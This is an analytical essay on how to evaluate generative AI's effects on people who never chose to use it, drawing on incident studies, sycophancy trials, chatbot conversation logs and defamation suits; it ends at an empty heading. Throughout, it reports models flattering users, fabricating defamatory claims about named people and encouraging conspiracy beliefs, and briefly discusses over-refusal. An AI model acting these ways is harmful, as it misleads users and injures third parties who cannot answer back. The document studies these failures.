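# Evaluating AI's Effects on People Who Never Chose to Interact with It

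## Who is affected without choosing to be

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Evaluations of how these systems affect people usually start with the user, for example by asking whether a chatbot speeds up their work or misleads them. But much of what these systems produce reaches other people too. It may be about them, arrive in their inbox, or appear in what they read and watch. Some of these people benefit and others are harmed, without having chosen to be involved.

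Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write to a tenant about a noisy neighbour, sends the letter, and posts the text to the building's group chat. The landlord is the *user*, a person or organisation that deliberately operates an AI system or asks it for something. Everyone else is a *non-user*, someone affected by a particular use of an AI system that they did not choose to take part in. The neighbour is a *described person* because the text is about them. This term also covers people who appear in generated images, audio or video. The tenant is a *recipient* because the landlord addressed the letter to them. The members of the group chat are *readers*, people who see or hear synthetic media that was not addressed to them.

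One person can hold several of these positions. The neighbour, for example, is probably in the group chat too. If the chatbot's letter mentioned two earlier warnings that never happened, and the other residents believed it and grew cold, the neighbour would be worse off because of a letter they may never have read. The tenant may have received a clearer and more polite letter than the landlord would have written alone, perhaps in the tenant's first language. An evaluator who interviewed only the landlord would learn that the chatbot wrote a decent letter in ten seconds, but not how it affected the tenant or the neighbour.

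### Indirect stakeholders and externalities

Value sensitive design, a method of building technology around human values that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, separates direct from indirect stakeholders. In the summary in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), direct stakeholders use or buy a system, while indirect stakeholders "never or rarely interact with the system as end users" but are still affected by it. Indirect stakeholders include neighbourhoods, nation states, future generations, animals and places with sacred meaning.

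Spiekermann and Winkler tried their own version of the method on a telemedicine start-up, whose doctors see patients by video and refer them to highly rated specialists. The indirect stakeholders included young doctors who had not yet built the reputation needed for a good rating. They may never use the app, but it can still direct patients to other doctors. Spiekermann and Winkler want designers to work with representatives of people like these, though which of them deserve a say, and how much, is a separate question.

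Friedman's term "indirect stakeholder" is close in meaning to "non-user", but it describes a person's relation to a system over time, hence the phrase "never or rarely". Whether someone is a non-user depends on their part in one particular use, so the same person can be a user in the morning and a non-user in the afternoon.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction, so the people inside it have no incentive to count it. Factory smoke is the usual negative example and vaccination the usual positive one, since it also protects people who are not vaccinated. For the landlord, let *b* be the benefit of using the chatbot, *c* its cost in money and time, and *eᵢ* the effect on each other person *i*, which can be positive or negative. The landlord has reason to use the chatbot whenever *b* > *c*, but everyone affected, taken together, gains only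 if *b* + Σ*eᵢ* > *c*. Someone who measures *b* and *c* perfectly can still get the sign of the total wrong in either direction, and a letter that is barely worth the landlord's trouble might help the tenant a lot.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether the companies involved bear costs of this kind. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that companies registered with the US securities regulator must file for investors, and checked whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The risk type was missing for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. It was also missing for 42% of fraud incidents, most of which involved someone misusing an AI system and leaving the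 victims with the loss, as in deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. These results are loosely consistent with the costs being externalities, but the researchers could see only disclosures, not costs, so some companies may have borne a cost without disclosing it.

### Neighbouring groups with different problems

Taken literally, the definition of a non-user would cover Shaun Thompson. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, officers reportedly arrested him near London Bridge in February 2024, almost immediately after he walked past a Metropolitan Police facial-recognition van, because the system had mistaken him for a suspect in an unrelated crime. He did not choose to take part, but his case is easier to evaluate than the neighbour's because the police ran the system to judge passers-by. An auditor can measure how often the system misidentifies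 the people it scans, and Thompson knows which institution to complain to. Nobody deployed the landlord's chatbot to assess the neighbour, and nobody keeps a list of the people its letters mention. The term "non-user" is therefore most useful for people whom generated material reaches or describes, leaving automated decisions about people to a separate field of study.

People whose work was used to train a model have a different complaint. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a talk by Li and Bickersteth on their incident research, discusses OpenAI's transcription of more than a million hours of YouTube video to train GPT-4. Any wrong to the people who made those videos happened before anyone typed a prompt, and it would still be a wrong if nobody ever did. It raises questions about consent and copyright. A person can be in both positions if a model trained on their posts later produces a false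 statement about them.

Workers whom AI displaces are harmed through the labour market. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning that other people's choices change prices and demand, which lowers the worker's wage or eliminates the job. Usually no single AI output, such as a letter or an image, caused the loss, so the harm can't be traced to a particular output and its maker. Employment and wage statistics are the right way to measure this harm.

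### When has someone chosen?

The definitions depend on the word "choose", and the landlord case is too clear-cut to test what that word covers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is a useful starting point. It sorts real incidents by who was harmed, and counts people as "interacting" with a system only if they do so both directly and intentionally.

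Someone who types a question into a search engine may get an AI-written summary above the links. They dealt with the system directly, since their words prompted the text, but they meant to search, and the company decided to answer with a summary. Under the two-part test, they are non-interacting. That seems right for the first summary they ever see, less right once they have come to rely on the summaries, and wrong if they type a follow-up question to the AI. They are also as easy to study as people who chose to use the AI, because the search company has their query and clicks on record, so a study of its users would include them, willing or not. If the summary makes a claim about a named dentist, the dentist is a described person on any reading.

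Suppose a resident adds an AI bot to the building's group chat. A member who never addresses the bot is still a reader of whatever it posts. Another member who asks it when the bins go out is a user for that exchange. The member who never addresses it could leave the chat, but would then miss notices about water shut-offs and lost parcels, so staying is weak evidence that they accept the bot. They may also be worse off than an ordinary reader, because the bot may be taking in everything they write.

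A daily chatbot user who finds a fake image of themselves online is easier to classify if "non-user" describes a person's role in a particular use of AI. They chose to have their own chatbot conversations but had no part in making the image, so they are a non-user in that case. A definition that sorted people into users and non-users overall would leave them out. As AI use spread, the number of people it counted as non-users would fall towards zero, even if people kept making fake images at the same rate.

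Li and Bickersteth's talk adds a real case. Zachariah Crabill, a lawyer in Colorado, filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the court denied the motion. Li and Bickersteth classify Crabill as the end user and Crabill's client as an individual beyond the end user. The client chose a lawyer, but did not choose the lawyer's tools unless the client knew about the chatbot and agreed to its use.

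A workable rule from these cases is that a person has chosen to take part in a use of AI if they knew AI was involved and could have declined without giving up something they needed. Both conditions come in degrees, so some people will be borderline, and a careful evaluator would report results with and without them.

### What hand-coded incidents show

Li and colleagues give the most direct evidence of how often generative AI harms people who had not chosen to interact with it. They manually filtered two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, for cases in which a generative system was at fault. This left 499 incidents. Two of the researchers trained together on a random tenth of them, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. For each incident,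 they recorded the kind of output, up to two harms, up to two types of people or groups harmed, and every failure that contributed.

The paper's scheme has three interacting parties (individual end users, organisations acting as end users, and the system's developers or deployers) and four non-interacting ones (individuals beyond the end user, organisations beyond the end user, communities, and society). Most incidents harmed someone in the non-interacting set. The paper gives no single percentage for this, but its breakdown by type of harm is heavily skewed toward that set. Harm to autonomy was the largest category, with 178 cases, mostly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. All but one of these cases harmed individuals or organisations beyond the end user. Political and economic harms accounted for 106 cases, and all but one fell on society. Only reputational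 harm tended to fall on interacting parties, as it did with Crabill.

Malicious use was the most common failure behind the incidents, with 198 cases, followed by problematic collection and use of data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), and hallucination (56), where a system presents false statements as fact. Undisclosed or unwelcome use covers AI output where people expected human work, such as the machine-written stories that overwhelmed some magazines' editors. Harm to parties who had not interacted with the AI most often came from malicious use and undisclosed or unwelcome use, while harm to those who had most often came from hallucination.

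The 198 cases of malicious use offer a rough check on the headline finding. Li and colleagues define malicious use as a bad actor using generative AI to facilitate harm to *others*, so in about 40% of the incidents the target was by definition someone other than the user, regardless of who counts as interacting. The rest of the majority is less clear-cut. It includes people whose data trained a model, who count as non-interacting in this scheme but not as "non-users" in the narrower sense above. It also includes "society", which contains many users.

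Li and colleagues conclude that tests of what a model can and cannot do, such as how often it hallucinates, mostly address harm to the people interacting with it. Harm to everyone else depends on what users do with the system, and it can occur even when the system works as intended, as when a chatbot writes a fluent scam message.

The claim that people who did not choose to participate bear most of the harm while missing out on the benefits goes further than the data support. The repositories collect reports of harm, and nobody files a report when a tenant gets a letter they can finally understand, so the data cannot show who benefits.

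### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Velázquez and colleagues had asked a similar question in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024) and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Li and colleagues, Velázquez's team analysed 639 incident reports and found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the AI system, and that most harms were non-malicious. In both studies, harm to autonomy was the most common kind.

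Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, since the earlier study covered all AI and theirs covered only generative AI, which is well suited to impersonation and fakery. They cite Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), who also found that most harms from speech-generating systems fell on people other than the person operating the system. This explanation is plausible, because a driver-assistance system that fails will often hurt the driver who switched it on, whereas a voice cloner mostly hurts people when it works as intended.

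The two studies differed in method as well as scope. Velázquez and colleagues had large language models classify the reports, while Li and colleagues read theirs themselves. They may also have defined "interacting" differently. Li and colleagues require the interaction to be intentional, but their description of the earlier result mentions only direct interaction. A coder could decide that Shaun Thompson interacted directly with the police camera that scanned his face, and so count his arrest as harm to the person interacting. If the interaction must be intentional, his arrest counts as harm to an outsider. This difference could change the classification of many of the hundreds of incidents involving cameras, scoring systems and automated checks.

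Li and colleagues' rules would also tend to favor recording harm to a community or society over harm to a single user. When an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, they kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group harmed. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they coded the worst case they could imagine.

Other coding schemes give different results. In the incident data behind *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI risks, users and "vulnerable groups" suffer the largest number of harms. In the autonomy category, where Li and colleagues found almost no harm to users, users have the most cases (29), followed by artists and other creators (15). But the two leading groups can overlap, because "vulnerable group" describes who someone is and "user" describes what they did, so a child talking to a chatbot fits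 both.

Someone could settle the disagreement with fairly little work by coding one set of incidents under both schemes, and Li and colleagues have published their coded data. Until then, their finding is good evidence about reported harm from generative AI but weak evidence about AI in general.

### What incident databases leave out

All of these studies count reports, and what gets reported depends largely on what journalists find worth covering. According to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), the AIAAIC Repository drew its first 1,500 or so entries from an estimated 10,000 media, research, legal and other reports. The paper notes that developers and deployers have little incentive to report harm themselves, since doing so exposes them to legal and reputational trouble. Consistent with this, the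 companies involved had reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their numbers. Deepfakes probably appear too often because they make good stories, while failures inside a company's development process and the quiet use of AI at work and university probably appear too rarely. Slow harms hardly appear at all, because both repositories define an incident as a single event. Job loss, for instance, appears once in the 499. Too many deepfakes would exaggerate the share of harm that falls on non-users, as would the absence of slow harms to users, such as dependence on a chatbot or fading skills. Li and colleagues say such harms could shift the balance over time. Leaving out the gradual loss of trust in what people read would have the opposite effect, because that harm falls largely on readers.

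The choice of database matters as much as the coding. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically detects incidents in international news. It uses a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Li and colleagues excluded the monitor because no person reviews its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. Other researchers rely heavily on it. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

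The mix of reports also changes from year to year. TIME found that reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while there were more reports of harm from people's own dealings with chatbots, including what the press calls ChatGPT psychosis. Li and colleagues finished their study in the first half of that year, so a repeat today might well find that users make up a larger share of those harmed. That could reflect a change in who gets hurt or in what editors want to print, and the reports alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

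Small harms are the hardest to detect. The landlord's letter would enter a database only if the neighbour learned of it, realised that a chatbot had written the false line, and interested a journalist or volunteer in a quarrel about noise. These databases can show that a kind of harm to non-users exists, and sometimes how it happened, but they can't be used to calculate its rate, because nobody has counted the letters that did no damage or those whose damage went unnoticed.

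## Why studies of users miss them

Unlike incident databases, studies of users can give rates, because a developer knows how many conversations it sampled and an experimenter knows how many people got the chatbot. But these studies count prompts, conversations and participants, so they leave out the neighbour in the landlord's letter. If one such letter in ten damaged a neighbour's standing in the building, the usual studies would probably not detect the harm.

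### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. An evaluator could request a thousand letters about noisy neighbours and count how many refer to warnings that were not in the prompt. The count would be useful because the false line is what hurts the neighbour. But the evaluator still wouldn't know how often landlords delete the line before sending the letter, or whether anyone in the building believes it.

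The model in the test may also behave differently from the product the landlord uses. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) notes that a model usually reaches the public along with other components, such as a company's instructions, a searchable database and content filters, which different firms may control. In the paper's example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. The system retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the situation as a crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. The result could be bad even if every component passed its own test. Neumann and Singh want auditors to follow the whole chain, which they draw from the model's provider through the application's developer to the user, so an auditor would have to extend it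 by a step to reach the tenant.

### Conversation logs

Logs show what people ask for, including things no benchmark designer would think of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They had language models rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

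These ratings concern the user, but the conversations are often about somebody else. When a conversation risked giving the user false beliefs, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. When users let the chatbot make moral judgments for them, the judgments were most often about people in their lives. In one group of conversations, users took the chatbot's verdicts as grounds for increasingly aggressive action against people such as neighbours, relatives and business opponents. Sharma and colleagues rated the effect on the user's judgment but had no way to rate the effect on the people the user acted against.

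The record also ends when the user copies the text and leaves. In about 50 instances, users sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, and then regretted it. Some reported that the other person had blocked or rejected them. The researchers know this only because those users came back to the same conversation and mentioned it. They found signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018% of conversations, which they consider a likely lower bound. The figure is an even weaker measure of harm to recipients, because it leaves out cruel messages that users were happy to have sent. It also leaves out recipients who were touched by a kind message.

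Some users came to believe in conspiracies with the chatbot's encouragement and then confronted the supposed conspirators. Most users who adopted such beliefs expressed no regret. These beliefs can endanger the person under suspicion, as the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI over her death.

Sharma and colleagues also screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they thought a chatbot should not empower such a user. That makes sense in a study of whether AI empowers its users. But malicious use was the most common failure in the incidents Li and colleagues coded, so the screening removed many of the conversations most likely to hurt someone else.

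### The sycophancy experiments

In a randomised trial, researchers assign volunteers to different versions of an AI system, or to none, and compare the results. This is the best way to show that the AI caused a change, but it measures the change only in the volunteers. Even for them, the results can be misleading if one participant's use affects another's outcome, which statisticians call interference.

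Experiments on *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much, illustrate the limits well because they studied conflict between two people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The team ran these tests in 2025, on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so current models may do better or worse.

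Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The percentages below compare participants who got sycophantic replies with those who got disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | What participants did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | Imagined being the author of a Reddit post and read one reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
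| Hypothetical, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | Did the same | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat | 800 | Discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The hypothetical experiments used four Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the post's author but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. For the live chat, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that they recruited 1,713 people for the live chat and screened out 881 who could not recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples. Another 32 failed an attention check.

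The researchers measured willingness to repair by averaging participants' agreement with three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The 28% is therefore a drop in the average rating, of 1.45 points on a seven-point scale, not the share of people who refused to apologise. The drop in the live chat was 0.49 points. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference to these results.

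The content of the replies may explain this. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or to consider that person's point of view. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. The researchers treat both findings as exploratory.

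Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because, they explain, participants often read neutral replies as approval. The 28% is therefore the difference between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. Disapproving replies may account for part of this difference by making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any AI, which might benefit the person waiting for the apology.

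In the experiments, the researchers recorded only what the participants believed, intended and wrote, and how they rated the AI. They did not record whether anyone in the live chat later apologised, or what happened to the other person. The hypothetical experiments had no other person to ask, but in the live chat there was at least one for each of the 800 participants.

In the Reddit disputes, it's a fair guess that less willingness to repair meant more harm to those people, since the community had blamed the author even after hearing only the author's side. The guess is less safe for the live chats, because the researchers deliberately sought ambiguous conflicts, so it's hard to know who owed whom an apology. One of the four examples was about making someone uncomfortable. That person might prefer never to hear from the participant again, but a participant who planned to get in touch and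 put things right would score well on repair.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, followed up with five experiments involving 3,075 people. This time they included a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

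The longest experiment divided 1,364 people into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the fourth had no AI. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating.

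Another of the experiments came closer to measuring effects on other people. Each of its 592 participants named someone they would normally go to for advice, then discussed a personal situation with an AI. After a sycophantic conversation, participants expected to need more effort to make that person understand them and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough.

The effect on the friend is hard to guess. A friend who hears less about a participant's problems may feel shut out or may be relieved. A participant who finds their friends slightly less satisfying might become worse company or hide it completely. The researchers asked only the participants, but each participant had named a confidant, and a later study could invite those confidants to answer a few questions.

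The team also ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, participants who had used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings, since a person can refuse to apologise without blaming the other side any more than before. But it makes it more likely that part of the effect they found came from the disapproving replies.

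### Ratings and training

Users' ratings are the cheapest evidence to collect, and developers use them both to evaluate models and to train them. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a preference model to predict which reply people will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

Suppose an AI could either tell the landlord that the neighbour is a menace or suggest hearing the neighbour's side first. If landlords prefer the first reply, training on their ratings will make replies like it more common. A rating reflects something like the landlord's own *b* − *c* but not *eᵢ*, the effect on each person besides the landlord.

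There is evidence that users prefer replies of this kind. In the three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions got more thumbs-up than average.

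This doesn't prove that training on approval has made chatbots worse for non-users. Developers also train models on written principles, which can include fairness to people outside the conversation. And users often approve of replies that are good for other people too. A landlord who asks for a letter to a tenant will probably rate a clear, polite one highly, and the tenant also benefits from it. But these safeguards are imperfect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that its developer had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential to distort.

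### Where non-users fit in a three-layer framework

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that evaluators should look beyond the model. It proposes three layers of evaluation, each of which adds context. The *capability* layer covers the system and its components, such as how often a model makes factual errors. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens when people encounter the system, such as whether they believe those errors. The *systemic impact* layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as a decline in trust in the media.

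Weidinger and colleagues define the interaction layer broadly enough to include some non-users. It covers unintended effects on a person "interacting or exposed to AI outputs", which includes the tenant who reads the letter and the residents who see it in the group chat. But most of their examples at this layer are about users, who might trust a system too much or find it hard to use, though they also mention workers who label harmful outputs.

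The neighbour is harder to place in this framework. Someone who never sees the letter neither interacts with the chatbot nor has direct exposure to its output, but can still suffer because other people read it. An evaluator at the systemic layer might study trust between neighbours across a city, but harm to one person would not show in the average. A small-scale systemic study may fit best. Weidinger and colleagues allow for these, giving the example of how an AI system changes care in a clinic, and an apartment building could also be treated as a system. They also say that the boundaries between layers are gradual. The framework can therefore include the neighbour, but an evaluator could work through all three layers without asking whom an output was about.

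Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer and few studied human interaction or systemic impact.

### What developers report

In a later review, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published afterwards, most from third parties. They used a scale of 0 to 3 to score how detailed the reporting was on seven topics. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Both groups covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, most consistently.

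Interviews with people who work at AI developers help explain the gap. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another linked companies' attention to toxic content to fear for their reputations. A little-publicized harm to someone who isn't a customer would rarely give a company any of these reasons to evaluate it.

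Some of the seven topics concern non-users. A privacy test can reveal that a model reproduces a stranger's personal details, and the stranger need not take part in the test. However, Reuel and colleagues found that developers reported very little on privacy. They also excluded effects on people and society from their review, because those depend on how someone deploys a model. That is reasonable for a review of what developers can test in advance, but it means that the low scores do not reflect the lack of evidence about what happened to non-users.

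System cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model and its safety tests, have a similar focus in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations from before the model's release, when users could not yet have sent its writing to other people, such as their tenants. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 summarises tests on usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity, and mentions an updated set of tests on tracking and surveillance. The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, included an assessment of the model's own welfare and a new section on users' experiences, but its summary of contents lists no similar section on the people the model's outputs reached.

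Still, many of these tests largely serve to protect non-users. A surveillance test matters most to the person someone wants to track. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model handles requests for help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the people who benefit are mostly potential victims.

The tests, though, record the model's response to a request. To estimate from a refusal rate how many people are defrauded, researchers would need to know how many fraudsters try, how often they succeed, and whether they switch to another model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies here. The analysis of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to recording outcomes for non-users, but only because a few users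 happened to mention that someone had blocked them.

### The case for studying users

One reason to keep studying users is that they notice things evaluators don't. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that simulated tests work badly for chatbots that adapt to each person. Two people from the same demographic group can read the same reply differently, and one person's view can change over time. For example, a user might enjoy food recommendations from their own culture and later feel stereotyped by them. Cha wants users to be able to flag harmful replies during a conversation, explain the problem if they wish, and see how others in their community have described similar ones.

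This criticism of simulated tests is persuasive, although Cha's is a position paper and offers no new data. Cha deliberately limits the argument to harms that users can identify in their own experience, so it does not show that users can report everything that matters. Yet one of Cha's examples of a severe harm that standard audits may miss is the generation of child sexual abuse material. A user who requested such an image would be unlikely to flag it, and a child shown in it could not flag it because the child is not part of the conversation.

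Cha's reasoning also supports a broader kind of study than Cha proposes. If harm depends on how a person experiences an output, an evaluator can't simulate the tenant's reaction to a letter any better than the landlord's, though the tenant is harder to find.

The other main defence is that developers can protect non-users without finding them. For instance, they can test whether a model will make up a crime about a named person, and retrain it if it does. This is quicker than waiting to measure the harm after it happens, and it protects people who would never have learned that they were at risk. For harms that are visible in the output itself, testing seems a better place to start than a survey of victims.

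Testing the chatbot works less well when the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. If the chatbot invents two earlier warnings to the neighbour, a good test can catch it. If the landlord invents them and asks the chatbot to include them, the chatbot may have no way of knowing they are false, though the neighbour is harmed just as much.

Refusals can also hurt non-users. A model that never wrote anything critical about a named person would get a perfect score on a defamation test. It would also refuse to help someone warn the other residents of their building about a neighbour who had threatened people, and those residents would go without the warning. OpenAI tests for unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe replies, which should catch some of these cases. But a developer deciding how many unnecessary refusals to accept in order to prevent one unsafe reply needs some idea of how much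 each harms people outside the conversation, which tests of outputs can't measure.

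## People about whom AI systems say false things

The landlord's chatbot might invent a warning that the neighbour never received, but several things have to happen before the neighbour suffers for it. An evaluation could count any of four events:

- *Possibility*: the system can produce a falsehood about a named person, given some prompt.
- *Production*: it does produce one, in response to a prompt that somebody really uses.
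- *Belief*: someone reads the falsehood and believes it.
- *Injury*: someone treats the person worse because of it.

The expected number of injuries to person *i* in a year is roughly *nᵢ* × *fᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *qᵢ*. Here *nᵢ* is the number of times someone reads an answer that mentions the person, *fᵢ* is the share of those answers that contain a damaging falsehood, *pᵢ* is the chance that the reader believes it, and *qᵢ* is the chance that a reader who believes it then treats the person worse.

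If people read 50 answers a year that mention the neighbour, and 2% contain a damaging falsehood, they read one such answer a year on average. It may have no effect if the reader knows the neighbour well, but a reader who is choosing a tenant may deny the neighbour a home because of it. A test of the chatbot can estimate *f* but not *p* or *q*, because the test has no readers.

### Testing models on named people

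OpenAI has tested its models with PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about real people. In the system card for its April 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, the company reported hallucination rates of 33% and 48%, respectively, compared with 16% for the older o1. Because o3 attempted more answers than o1, it gave more correct ones (59% against 47%) as well as more false ones. An error rate therefore depends partly on how often a model declines to answer.

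In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models to write biographies of people who had Wikipedia pages. They split each biography into single claims, which human checkers compared with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 58% of ChatGPT's claims, and the models did worse on more obscure people.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead a model to make errors even if the training text contained none, because it can't work out an arbitrary fact such as a birthday from a general pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one without later rounds of training) should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In a small demonstration in the paper, three popular models answered a question about the title of co-author Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or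 year.

These models are old by now, and current ones may do much better. The effect of obscurity matters more here than the exact error rates, because a tester can get very different results by choosing different names. Suppose a model errs in 2% of answers about celebrities and 30% of answers about everyone else. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 16%. If 95% of real questions are about celebrities, the rate in actual use is 3.4%, but it is still 30% for someone obscure, such as a neighbour. Few people will ever ask a chatbot about that neighbour, but those who do may include an employer deciding whether to hire them or a landlord deciding whether to rent to them.

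The choice of prompts matters just as much. *HALoGEN* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, includes questions about meetings between historical figures who could not have met. GPT-4 Turbo accepted the false premise in 3 of 1,504 answers, while Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, did so in 1,310 of 1,494. Leading questions like these are a good way to show that a model can say false things about people, but they are evidence that it does so in actual use only if real users ask similar questions.

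Users sometimes enter loaded prompts. In a case before LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, two publishing companies complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Someone had searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete function had suggested. The first lines of the overview affirmed that the shop was known for dubious practices. A tester who entered only the shop's name might have missed the problem. The text also differed between searches on 20 and 26 January 2026, so a single search per name would give a poor estimate.

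Some names are easily confused with others, and a test of randomly chosen names would include few of them. The Munich overviews attributed the conduct of unrelated firms to the publishers, and the leading source they cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, similarly alleges that Google's answers described him as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). His story involves a prisoner serving a life sentence, so the system may have merged the two men.

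The tester also has to decide which errors count. A wrong dissertation title is unlikely to harm Kalai. The Munich court considered harm when it refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt-collection firm. It did not think the claim was damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Whether a statement is false can also depend on context. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes a Frankfurt case from September 2025. The court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview was ultimately not false.

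### What courts have decided so far

Court cases can provide evidence about belief and injury, since the parties often argue about who read a statement and what harm it did. Like incident reports, they can't show how often such harm occurs, because the person has to discover the output and find a lawyer, and some disputes end before a judge examines the facts. For instance, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that the activist Robby Starbuck dropped an earlier suit over a Meta chatbot.

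| Case | Disputed output | Where the case stands |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host faced accusations of embezzlement | The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers used scams and subscription traps | The court issued a preliminary injunction on 28 May 2026; Google said in June that it would appeal |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist faced accusations of sexual assault and had a criminal record | The judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026; Starbuck still has to prove his allegations |
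| Keene v. Google, Illinois | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence | The judge let part of the suit proceed in September 2026; Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general was suing a solar company | The company sued in March 2025; its account of its losses is an allegation |

### Did anyone believe it?

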